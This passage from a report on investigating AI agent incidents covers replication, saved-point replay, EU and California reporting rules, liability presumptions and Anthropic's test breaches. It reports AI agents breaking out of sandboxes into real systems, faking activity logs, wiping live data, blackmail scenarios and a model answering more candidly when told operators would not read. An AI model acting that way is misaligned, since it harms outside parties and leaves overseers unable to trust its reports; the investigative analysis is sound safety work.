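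No agent passed a key to another or attacked anything in these runs, and the agents ran on a different company's model. According to METR, an agent set up the message board in the real incident, whereas here the configuration pointed to one. The result supports the narrow claim that listing a board can lead stuck agents to use it, but it can't show why about 700 agents later joined an attack.

### What a replication leaves open

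Incident reports rarely give the model and its version, the system prompt, or the earlier conversation. A replication therefore has to use substitutes for these, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that conclusions drawn from substitutes deserve less confidence. Newer models may also behave better than the one involved. On 63 of the replications, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of its runs with the hazard present, compared with 15% to 35% for the five main models. If a current model passes, the agent in the original incident might still have failed.

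The software around the model can also affect the result. In the researchers' own agent loop, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wiped the Replit data in one of three runs. In Anthropic's product Claude Code, it asked for permission each time. Three runs are too few to measure the difference, but an investigator should use the real product where possible.

Even a perfect estimate of the average effect can't establish what caused a particular incident. The replications show that a shared database can cause a coding agent to destroy live data. To establish that this happened at SaaStr, investigators would need Replit's logs of the commands the agent ran. If the logs recorded a test clearing the table, the replications would match the incident closely. If they recorded a direct command to delete the data, investigators would have to ask whether separate databases would have blocked it.

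### Re-running from a saved point

With the original records, investigators can restore the agent to a moment before the harm, change one thing and let it continue. They should also restart it without the change, because an agent may do better on a second try anyway. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used this comparison to test how well AI models diagnose failed runs. They restored a simulated back office to its exact earlier state, replaced one of the agent's actions and let the same agent continue five times. As a control, they replayed the original action in the same way and subtracted its success rate. Across 62 failures, the best model's replacements raised the success rate by 51 percentage points. But a successful repair may not identify the original cause, because a good late decision can make up for an early mistake.

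Suppose the vendor in the overdose case has kept the exact version of the agent and restores it to the moment before it read the note. The agent orders 50 mg in 6 of 20 runs with the original scan and in 0 of 20 with a darker decimal point. A one-sided Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of 0.01, so the faint decimal point very probably affects the dose it orders.

The probability that the faint point caused the error that night is less certain. After 20 clean control runs, the error rate with a darkened point could still be as high as about 16%. If we take 30% as the true rate with the faint point, and assume that darkening the point never causes an error, the probability of causation could be as low as 46%. Extending the control to 200 runs would cost the vendor very little, and if all were clean, the upper limit on the error rate would fall to about 2% and the probability of causation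 would be at least 94%.

Errors in restoring a saved point can be easy to miss. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies behaved identically to one another in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had omitted the position in the random number sequence, and restoring it removed every difference. Investigators should therefore compare an unedited restart with the original run, not only with another restart.

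Investigators must also be clear about what they are changing. If they deleted the line about the shared database from the Replit agent's transcript but left the database shared, they would be testing the effect of the agent's information, and they would have to separate the databases to test the hazard itself. A saved point can also come too late. Once the hospital's agent has read the note as 50, restarting it from there can test only later safeguards.

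For those safeguards, investigators may not need the model. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) replays the recorded model output and reruns only the chosen software. In one example, a tool without a limit sells about $190,000 of shares in response to a request for about $1,000, and a version with a cap blocks the sale. The hospital could feed the recorded 50 mg order into its software with a maximum dose switched on. *Chronicle* has so far covered only six small incidents with simulated model outputs, but its logic is simple and the test is easy to run.

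Re-running can also test the reasons a model gives for its actions. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) restarted models partway through their written reasoning in scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone. Sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether the models resorted to blackmail, even though a reader of the transcript might have taken them for the motive. Resampling the model's own text also gave more stable results than inserting sentences written by someone else. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples an agent's individual steps and measures how the outcomes shift, although its validation used only synthetic cases.

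Wang and colleagues also used saved points. They cut off 208 harmful runs at the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again under various edits. In 118 runs, at least one edit removed a cause of the harm, and in 62 of those, several edits did. In the other 90 runs, no single edit identified a cause.

Restarting from a saved point is better for finding what caused one particular incident, provided that investigators have the original model and can verify the restoration. A full replication is better when outside investigators lack the necessary records, when the hazard took effect before the earliest saved point, or when a company wants to know whether the same hazard would affect its next model. Developers can do both, as Anthropic did after its models broke into real systems during tests.

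## What reporting rules and courts require

Replaying an incident can take weeks, but a company may have to report it to a regulator within days. The vendor might therefore have to report the overdose even if its agent turns out to have played no part. A court deciding on compensation rules later and needs much more evidence. The table shows roughly what each legal question requires.

| Legal question | What someone has to show | Evidence in the overdose case |
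|---|---|---|
| Must the vendor report it? | Serious harm and a plausible link to the agent | The patient's record and the agent's order for 50 mg |
| Was the agent defective? | The agent was less safe than people were entitled to expect | The vendor's March test and the missing limit on doses |
| Must the vendor pay under product liability law? | A defect, an injury and a causal link between them | The handwritten note, the agent's log and the pump's memory |
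| Must the vendor pay for negligence? | Carelessness that caused the injury | What the vendor did after the March test |

If the nurse mis-keyed the pump, the agent might still be defective, but the vendor would owe this patient nothing for the defect.

### When the EU AI Act requires a report

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. "High-risk" is the Act's category for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and some medical devices. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

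- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The term "indirectly" is broad. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) gives an example from the Commission's draft guidance in which an AI system gets a medical analysis wrong and the patient is harmed only after a clinician acts on it. The provider would still have to report the incident. The draft (European Commission, 2025) requires the incident to be "causal, or likely to be causal", and its examples of incidents and malfunctions include misclassifications and temporary downtime.

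The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. It must also meet deadlines that run from the day it (or in some cases the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident.

| Type of incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
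| Death | 10 days |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days |

The Commission's wording, "likely to be causal," suggests that a provider can be "aware" of a serious incident before it has finished working out the cause. A provider could argue otherwise, because an event is by definition a serious incident only if the system led to the harm. But the 15-day limit could then never expire before the provider finished investigating, which would defeat the purpose of a deadline.

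The Act gives no percentage for a reasonable likelihood. Suppose a provider reports 100 events, and the average chance that its system contributed is 30%. The provider will have complied with the law, but about 70 of the reports will concern harms to which its system did not contribute.

Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, but the provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. A provider that patched its agent soon after an incident without telling them could therefore break the rule, even if the patch worked.

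The overdose would probably be reported to a different authority. If the agent counts as a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and the EU's medical device rules cover the injury. Those rules similarly set a general limit of 15 days and require a report once a causal link is reasonably possible.

### Dates, and guidance that is still a draft

The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, has made it less clear when Article 73 starts to apply. Under the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

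Article 73 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so on a literal reading the reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2026. But until the classification rules apply, it is hard to say that any system is legally high-risk, so the duty may apply to nobody. The Latvian central bank's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for reporting as well. The later start seems the better reading, though a cautious provider might not want to rely on it.

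According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market by those dates only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The Omnibus also redirects some reports to the Commission's AI Office. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that this applies when the same company built both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it.

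The guidance does not appear to be final. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November, and Latvijas Banka still listed it as a draft after the Omnibus came into force. If so, its examples are only the Commission's provisional view. This matters because the Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out.

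### Incidents with several systems

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the draft assumes one system and one event. One of their examples is Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without explicit agreement. Another is a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which the attacker split the work into tasks that each looked harmless, so there was no single event to report.

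The Act's wording seems broad enough to cover the earlier example of three agents that together overloaded a hospital's server, since each agent at least indirectly led to the failure. The difficulty is that each vendor can see only its own 60 requests a second, which look normal. Only the hospital sees all 180, and Article 73 puts the main duty to report on providers. Guidance instructing hospitals to pass the combined request data to every vendor involved would help more than a new definition of causation.

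Better causal guidance wouldn't make every example reportable. Higher fuel prices don't obviously fall under any of the four harms, so the algorithms' providers might have nothing to report even if everyone agreed on the cause. Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance to cover cumulative and non-physical harm too, which is a larger change. They also note that the draft gives users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report. This criticism may be more useful, because outsiders are often the first to notice a pattern that no single provider can see.

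### California and the EU on the Hugging Face attack

Nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Even so, California did not require a report, while the EU received one.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The law lists four kinds:

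- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, a term the law reserves for dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that results in death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

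At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office added that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

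The exclusion may be narrower than that, because it applies only to deception and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. METR found that the agents had also faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception that nobody was trying to elicit. The attack could therefore be reportable, but anyone arguing this would still have to show that it revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The officials' answer is understandable, since there were no deaths or injuries.

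A European Commission spokesperson confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified the Commission of the attack, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. The obvious legal basis is Article 55 of the AI Act, which the Omnibus did not delay. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that this article requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, so an incident can qualify even if no one is hurt.

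*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable but that future attacks may not be. Other lawyers doubt that the Act applies at all, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story. OpenAI had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and asked the company for more.

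A company can also report an incident that it may not have to report. From May to July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki as a noticeboard. Researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that a little-used wiki full of agents' messages meets the Act's definition of a serious incident.

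Hennis points out that OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, under which a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This makes doubtful cases easier to report. But OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

Whether a report exists therefore depends on the jurisdiction, the wording of the threshold and how cautious the company is. An investigator can't treat a missing report as evidence that the system was safe or that it played no part. A company that doesn't file a report can still face other legal scrutiny, and California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the attack. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would have settled whether California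 required a report.

### Crash reports that ignore the cause

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, avoids the question of causation almost entirely. Its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021 and amended in 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. For driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, the crash must also have had a serious result, such as a death or an airbag deployment. Under the 2025 version, companies must report the most serious crashes within five days.

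The data can therefore include a crash in which another driver hits a robotaxi from behind at a red light, or one in which the driver switched the system off 20 seconds before impact. The order also covers crashes in which the vehicle touched nothing, if someone merely alleges that its steering or braking contributed.

It is sensible to base the reporting duty on whether the system was on, because the company can look that up and the regulator can check it. If a company had to report only the crashes its system caused, it would have to judge its own product first, and it could leave out every crash that it blamed on the driver.

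The crash reports can't be read as a list of system failures. If drivers use a system for 30% of their motorway miles and it has no effect on safety, it will still be on in about 30% of their motorway crashes. NHTSA also warns that its totals are not adjusted for how many vehicles a company has or how far they drive, that several companies may report the same crash, and that some companies learn of more crashes because their cars transmit data automatically.

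Reports are much better evidence of what a vendor knew than of what caused an incident. If a vendor tells a regulator in June that its agent may have misread a decimal point before an overdose, an investigator looking at another overdose in September can use the dated report to show that the vendor had already identified the possibility. The report does not prove that the agent misread anything on either occasion.

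### Inferring carelessness from an accident

Some rules let a court infer an accident's cause from the accident itself. The oldest is *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v. Boadle*, an English case of 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. He couldn't say what the warehouse's staff had done wrong, but the court held that barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless.

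American courts traditionally set three conditions for inferring negligence from an accident. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily doesn't happen without negligence, the defendant must have controlled whatever caused it, and the injured person must not have caused it. In most states, a jury may infer negligence when these conditions are met, but doesn't have to.

The usual wording of the first condition contains a subtle mistake about probability. Suppose careful vendors cause a certain accident once in a million orders and careless vendors cause it once in 100,000. If one vendor in 20 is careless and all of them handle the same number of orders, careless vendors cause only 34% of these accidents. Such accidents are therefore rare without negligence, but most of those that do happen involve none. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary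 of US law, avoids this mistake with a more recent wording, which requires that the accident be of a type that ordinarily happens *because of* negligence.

Control is likely to be the harder condition to meet for AI. In the invented case where an agent orders the same tenfold dose for 400 patients within a minute, the vendor controls the model, the hospital controls its permissions, and an intruder may have controlled both. One possible solution comes from *Ybarra v. Spangard*, a 1944 California case in which a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. The court let him proceed against all the doctors and nurses who had looked after him while he was unconscious, and expected them to explain the injury. Courts have generally treated the case as exceptional.

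### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

The US malfunction doctrine does a similar job for products. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, a court may infer that a defect caused the harm, without proof of any specific defect, on two conditions:

1. The incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect.
2. In this particular case, it was not solely the result of other causes.

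The defect must also have existed at the time of sale, which is easier to infer for a new product than for one that owners have used and repaired for ten years.

The second condition is the harder one to meet. In *Speller v. Sears, Roebuck* (2003), a family blamed a fatal house fire on a refrigerator's wiring, and the manufacturer blamed grease on the stove. New York's highest court let the case go to trial because the family had expert evidence that the fire did not start at the stove. Without that evidence, the fire alone would not have been enough for a trial.

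A court can let a jury infer a software defect from other evidence even if experts have not found the precise fault. A federal judge in California did this in 2013 by refusing to throw out a suit over a Toyota Camry that had allegedly accelerated by itself.

In the overdose case, the first condition might be met, because an agent that turns 5.0 into 50 has plainly failed at its job. But the patient would still need the pump's memory, or equally good evidence, to address the possibility that the nurse keyed in the wrong dose. US courts have also disagreed about when software counts as a product.

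### The EU's new presumptions

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 directive. A manufacturer is liable even if it was not careless, but Article 10 normally requires the injured person to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The article also lists situations in which a court must presume some of these elements.

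| What the court presumes | What the patient has to show | How this might apply to the overdose |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The vendor failed to disclose relevant evidence as the directive requires | The vendor refuses to hand over the agent's logs |
| A defect | The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The agent lacks a safeguard that medical device law requires |
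| A defect | An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | The logs show that the agent turned 5.0 into 50, and the patient received 50 |
| A causal link | The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The March test proves the flaw, and tenfold doses are typical of it |
| A defect, a causal link, or both | Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and the defect or link is likely | The logs survive, but nobody can explain what the model did |

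The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions.

### Working through the overdose

Suppose the hospital is in the EU, the vendor first sold the agent in February 2027, and the patient sues the vendor. The medical record proves the damage. The patient next asks the court to order disclosure, which requires only a plausible claim. The vendor must then produce the relevant evidence it has, although the court can protect trade secrets.

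The vendor has to disclose only evidence that it has. If it deleted the logs after 30 days under its normal policy, it has nothing to disclose, and the patient probably can't use this presumption. A vendor that keeps few records might therefore do better in court than one that keeps its logs and refuses to share them.

The Omnibus also weakens the presumption for broken safety rules. The patient would naturally rely on the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but the Omnibus delays these until August 2028 for medical devices. Until then, the patient would need to show a breach of some other safety rule to use the presumption.

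If the logs show that the agent turned 5.0 into 50, the patient may be able to rely on the presumption that a product is defective when it obviously malfunctions. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes during normal use. The patient must still show that the malfunction caused the bleeding, and the presumption doesn't help if the dispute is about whether the 50 came from the agent or the nurse.

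The presumption of a causal link addresses that dispute. The patient uses the March test to prove that the agent loses decimal points. Because a tenfold overdose is what one would expect from that flaw, the court presumes that the flaw caused the patient's overdose. The ATSB would not accept that presumption in a safety investigation.

The vendor could rebut the presumption if the pump's memory shows that the agent ordered 5.0 and the nurse typed 50. The vendor could also run the preserved version on the original scan. If the agent reads the note correctly 200 times in a row, its error rate on that note is probably below 1.5%, and an error by the nurse becomes a much better explanation.

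If a court presumes a defect because a vendor withheld its logs, it would struggle to presume a causal link as well. Nobody knows what the presumed defect is, so it is hard to say which kind of damage is typical of it.

The last presumption, for complex cases, depends heavily on what "likely" means. In a common-law country such as Ireland, a claimant ordinarily has to show only that something is more likely than not, so showing that it is "likely" may not be much easier. In Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced of a fact, it could be much easier than meeting the usual standard.

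### The defence that nobody could have known

One of the manufacturer's defences in Article 11 is that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The manufacturer has to prove this, and the test is objective, based on the most advanced knowledge available, whether or not the company had it.

The vendor's March measurement would defeat this defence. Without that test, the vendor could truthfully say it didn't know about the flaw, but it would probably still lose because the flaw was discoverable. An ordinary test on about 1,500 handwritten notes would very likely have revealed it.

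The defence is more plausible for a failure that no known test would have revealed, such as a new kind of behaviour that appears only when thousands of agents interact. Even then, the relevant period includes the time the product remains within the manufacturer's control. If the vendor can still update the agent in May, knowledge available in May counts, not just knowledge available in February. EU countries can also restrict the defence.

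The manufacturer normally also has a defence if the defect arose after the sale. It can't use that defence if the defect came from a software update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update that the product needed to stay safe.

### Should courts presume a defect?

The main argument for these presumptions is that the company has the evidence. A patient can't inspect the model, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun's levels of access show how little an outsider can establish from inputs and outputs alone. Without presumptions like these, claims about the most opaque systems would be the most likely to fail, and companies would have less reason to make their systems easy to investigate.

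The objection is that a presumption of a causal link can make a vendor liable for harm its product did not cause. Suppose 50 patients at hospitals using the agent receive tenfold doses in a year, 20 because the agent misread a note and 30 because a nurse mis-keyed a pump. All 50 can prove the flaw from the March test, but no other evidence survives. With the presumption, the vendor must pay all 50, which is wrong in 30 cases. Without it, the chance that the agent caused any one overdose is 40%, so all 50 claims fail, which is wrong in 20 cases.

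On these figures the presumption makes more mistakes, so accuracy alone can't justify it. Its defenders can fairly argue that it gives the vendor a reason to keep good records, which would reduce both kinds of mistake. This argument is strong for the agent's logs, which the vendor controls, but weaker for the pump's memory, which belongs to the hospital.

Some people fall ill soon after a vaccination by coincidence, just as some die soon after using a chatbot. The EU's highest court dealt with this problem under the old directive in *W and Others v. Sanofi Pasteur* (2017). A man had developed multiple sclerosis soon after a hepatitis B vaccination, and medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link. The court allowed national judges to rely on strong circumstantial evidence, such as the timing and the lack of a family history, but it did not allow a rule under which certain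 facts would always prove causation.

The new directive requires national courts to presume a causal link when its conditions are met. How often this leads courts to attribute coincidental harm to a product will depend on how strictly they read "typical" and "likely", and on how easily they let companies rebut the presumption. Strict readings seem wise where the same harm is common without the product. The presumption adds little to the existing evidence where the harm almost never happens without the product, as with 400 identical overdoses in a minute.

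### What a presumed defect says about the hazard

Courts use presumptions to decide which party loses when there isn't enough evidence. If a vendor withholds its logs and the court therefore presumes a defect, that finding is enough to support compensation, but it doesn't identify what was wrong with the agent. Engineers can't use it to fix the agent, and other hospitals can't use it to check whether their own agents have the same flaw.

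The refusal is some evidence that the logs are unfavourable, since a vendor with favourable logs would usually want to show them. But the vendor might also be protecting trade secrets or other patients' records. A safety investigator should record the refusal and look for independent evidence of the hazard. If there is none, the investigator should list the hazard's existence as "undetermined", whatever the court decided.

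A defect that a court infers from the accident deserves more weight, provided the claimant properly addressed other explanations. But such an inference usually doesn't identify the hazard. The Camry ruling, for example, meant only that a jury could find some defect in the car.

Anyone who uses a judgment as evidence in a later investigation should therefore find out which parts the claimant proved and which the court presumed. If the patient proved the decimal-point flaw from the March test and the court presumed only the causal link, the judgment supports an existence finding well but a contribution finding poorly. It is not evidence of whether the vendor knew about the flaw, because the directive did not require the patient to prove knowledge.

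## Writing separate findings: the Anthropic test breaches

A safety report can keep what investigators proved apart from what they inferred by giving each conclusion its own finding, with its evidence and a level of confidence. For the overdose, three findings might read:

- **Existence:** On the night of the overdose, the agent misread decimal points in about 2 of every 1,000 handwritten notes. Confidence is high, because the vendor had measured this in March on the same version.
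- **Knowledge:** The vendor knew the error rate from March. The hospital had the evidence to identify tenfold errors once its pharmacists had corrected eleven of them. Confidence is high for the vendor and moderate for the hospital, where different pharmacists may each have seen only one or two.
- **Contribution:** Undetermined. The agent ordered 50 mg, but the hospital has lost the note, so nobody can tell whether the doctor wrote 5.0 or 50.

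A single finding that "a known flaw in the agent led to the overdose" would hide the lack of evidence for the last part.

This format is harder to apply to four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. In each, a Claude model entered real computer systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to a mistake in the test set-up, but less than six weeks later it also blamed the models.

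### The Canadian model

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada sorts its findings into three classes. The table gives definitions and examples from its *Findings from TSB investigation M23A0169* (2026). That investigation covered the *Titan*, a submersible that imploded on its way to the wreck of the *Titanic* in June 2023, killing all five people on board.

| Class | What belongs in it | Example from the *Titan* |
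|---|---|---|
| Causes and contributing factors | Conditions, acts or safety deficiencies that caused or contributed to the accident | The operator, OceanGate, relied on an acoustic system to warn of hull failure but had never shown that it would give enough warning. |
| Risk | Conditions, unsafe acts or deficiencies that were present but not found to be a factor, and that could do harm in future | If operators lack detailed emergency plans, the lives of those involved are at risk. |
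| Other | Points that settle a controversy, identify a mitigating circumstance or are otherwise worth recording | OceanGate's procedure for missed communications did not require it to start an emergency response immediately. |

The board wrote two of its four risk findings as "if" statements and a third as a "when" statement, so a reader is unlikely to mistake them for causes. The fourth is that Canada's approach to oversight "enabled" the *Titan* to operate without independent verification. That sounds like a cause, but the board could have called it one only with evidence that an inspection would have kept the submersible out of the water. The board also marks uncertainty within a finding, as when it concluded that damage from repeated dives "likely" led the hull to fail progressively.

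This system has no separate class for findings about knowledge. One finding on causes includes the statement that OceanGate did not know how long the hull would remain safe. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* adds that the transport ministry knew the *Titan* was operating from St. John's but not that it was unregistered. AI incident investigators should put such statements in separate findings, since a reader may want to know what each party knew.

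Whether a hazard was known can depend on the party. In May 2025 a floatplane overturned on take-off in Quebec because an apprentice mechanic had installed a control chain backwards, and the pilot died. The hazard was well known in the field. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A25Q0051* (2026), Canadian and US investigators had already examined several accidents involving wrongly connected controls, and the ministry had issued a notice on inspecting control systems in 2001. But the apprentice hadn't consulted the manual and didn't know about its warning.

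The same report says that people without flotation devices are more likely to drown. Neither person on board wore one, but rescuers found the pilot's body inside the aircraft, where a flotation device might not have helped. The lack of flotation devices is therefore a risk worth recording, but nobody has shown that it contributed to the pilot's death.

By law, the board's findings do not assign fault or liability. Before publication, the board sends a confidential draft to people and organisations with a direct interest in the findings, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Investigation process* (2026). An AI company could do the same with the victims of an incident.

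### Four breaches during tests

All four Anthropic incidents happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises built by the testing company Irregular, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products. The details in the table come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September.

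| Model | What it did | How it described its targets | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | As part of a simulation | It ran out of time |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Entered a real company's systems, and in at least one run changed user records | As real, but part of the exercise | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the target stopped responding |
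| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated party's systems | As part of a replica of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Gained control of an outsider's machine and read personal information | As part of the exercise | It used up its budget, after eight failed attempts to give up |

Anthropic started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It searched about 141,000 test runs and found three of the incidents within a day. That search missed some transcripts, and the fourth incident, from January, came to light in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The number of known incidents therefore depended partly on how the company searched.

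### From operational failure to biased reasoning

Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Its main reason for this judgement was that the models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, so they had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones. The models' written reasoning seemed to confirm this.

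By 31 August the company had added two problems with the models themselves, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes as motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It leaves open some questions about what the models knew. The September assessment calls the two problems biased reasoning and recklessness. In it, Anthropic also says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

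Most of the new evidence came from experiments on the transcripts. For Mythos 5, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the incident by itself and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly labelled about 1% of them as real, described 72% as simulated, and said nothing either way about the other 27%.

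This comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat. The copies had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. They also hadn't read the prompt that gave the original model a good reason to expect a simulation. A useful control would be to show the copies outputs from a genuine simulation. If they called most of those real too, the 79% would be much weaker evidence of bias. How Anthropic chose the outputs also matters, because the 1% represents three cases, which implies a sample of about 300 from a run of nearly 1,900 actions.

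The prompt is only a partial excuse, though. Suppose it justified initial odds of 99 to 1 against a real connection, and each output was three times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. Five independent outputs would multiply the odds in favor of a real connection by 243, making one 71% likely. Outputs within a single run are not independent, but Mythos 5 saw far more than five.

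Anthropic also edited the transcript and let the model continue. Adding clues that the target was real, at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of runs with or without the clues. This is the strongest evidence against the July reading, because a model that attacked only because it thought everything was simulated should have attacked less often when given the clues.

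When told explicitly that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued with its original plan, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to stay within the task's scope made it stop 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three turns since the reminder. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect".

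The other two models it studied closely gave different results. Opus 4.7 already described its target as real, so further evidence that it was real made no difference. The model took some action against the target in about 69% of unedited reruns. With an added notice that access was not permitted, it did so in about 23%, and in those reruns it almost always only read information. Opus 4.7 apparently hadn't checked whether it had permission.

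In July, Anthropic had been cautiously optimistic because its newest model, the internal research model, stopped when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic reran it from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It may have stopped the first time by luck, so the incident was poor evidence that the model was safe. Anthropic had warned in July that three isolated incidents could not support firm comparisons between models.

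### What the experiments can't settle

Anthropic says that models don't always write down everything that affects their decisions, and that their answers change with the wording of a question. For example, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary follow-up question, but in 27% when the question included a promise that operators would not read the answer. Anthropic also tried to read the model's internal activity directly and found weak signs that the model doubted its own statements, but it considers these results inconclusive because the tools can produce made-up explanations.

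Edited transcripts start partway through an attack, so the model may continue misbehaving because the earlier text contains misbehaviour. The edits and simulated replies may also be unrealistic.

Language models graded most of the results, and people could not check them all, so Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates. At the same point in the Mythos 5 transcript, for example, the model went ahead in about 45% of runs in one experiment and about 77% in another that scored its behaviour differently.

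### Findings on the internet connection

The July reading was that the incidents were mainly either a set-up problem or a model problem. Investigators who write separate findings don't have to choose, because both hazards could be necessary for the same breach. The table lists findings on the connection.

| Finding | Wording | Confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | In all four incidents, the test environment could reach the public internet, although the prompt said it could not. | Near certain | The breaches themselves |
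| Knowledge | Anthropic recognised the open connection on 23 July. It had had a transcript that revealed it since January. | High for Anthropic. Irregular's knowledge is undetermined. | Anthropic's account, and the date of the earliest incident |
| Contribution | Without the connection, these runs would not have reached outside systems. | Near certain | How a sealed network works |

Nearly all the evidence that the hazard existed comes from the record of the incident itself. That is usually a warning sign, but it is acceptable here because a model can't publish software to a real public registry without a connection to it. The registry and the affected organisations also have records that Anthropic doesn't control. Investigators could confirm the finding by restoring the test environment and trying to contact an outside address from it.

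The finding about who knew of the misconfiguration needs more care. Anthropic said in July that neither it nor its partner, Irregular, had known about it. An Axios story, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), reports that Irregular was still conducting its own investigation at the time, so Anthropic's statement is weak evidence of what Irregular knew.

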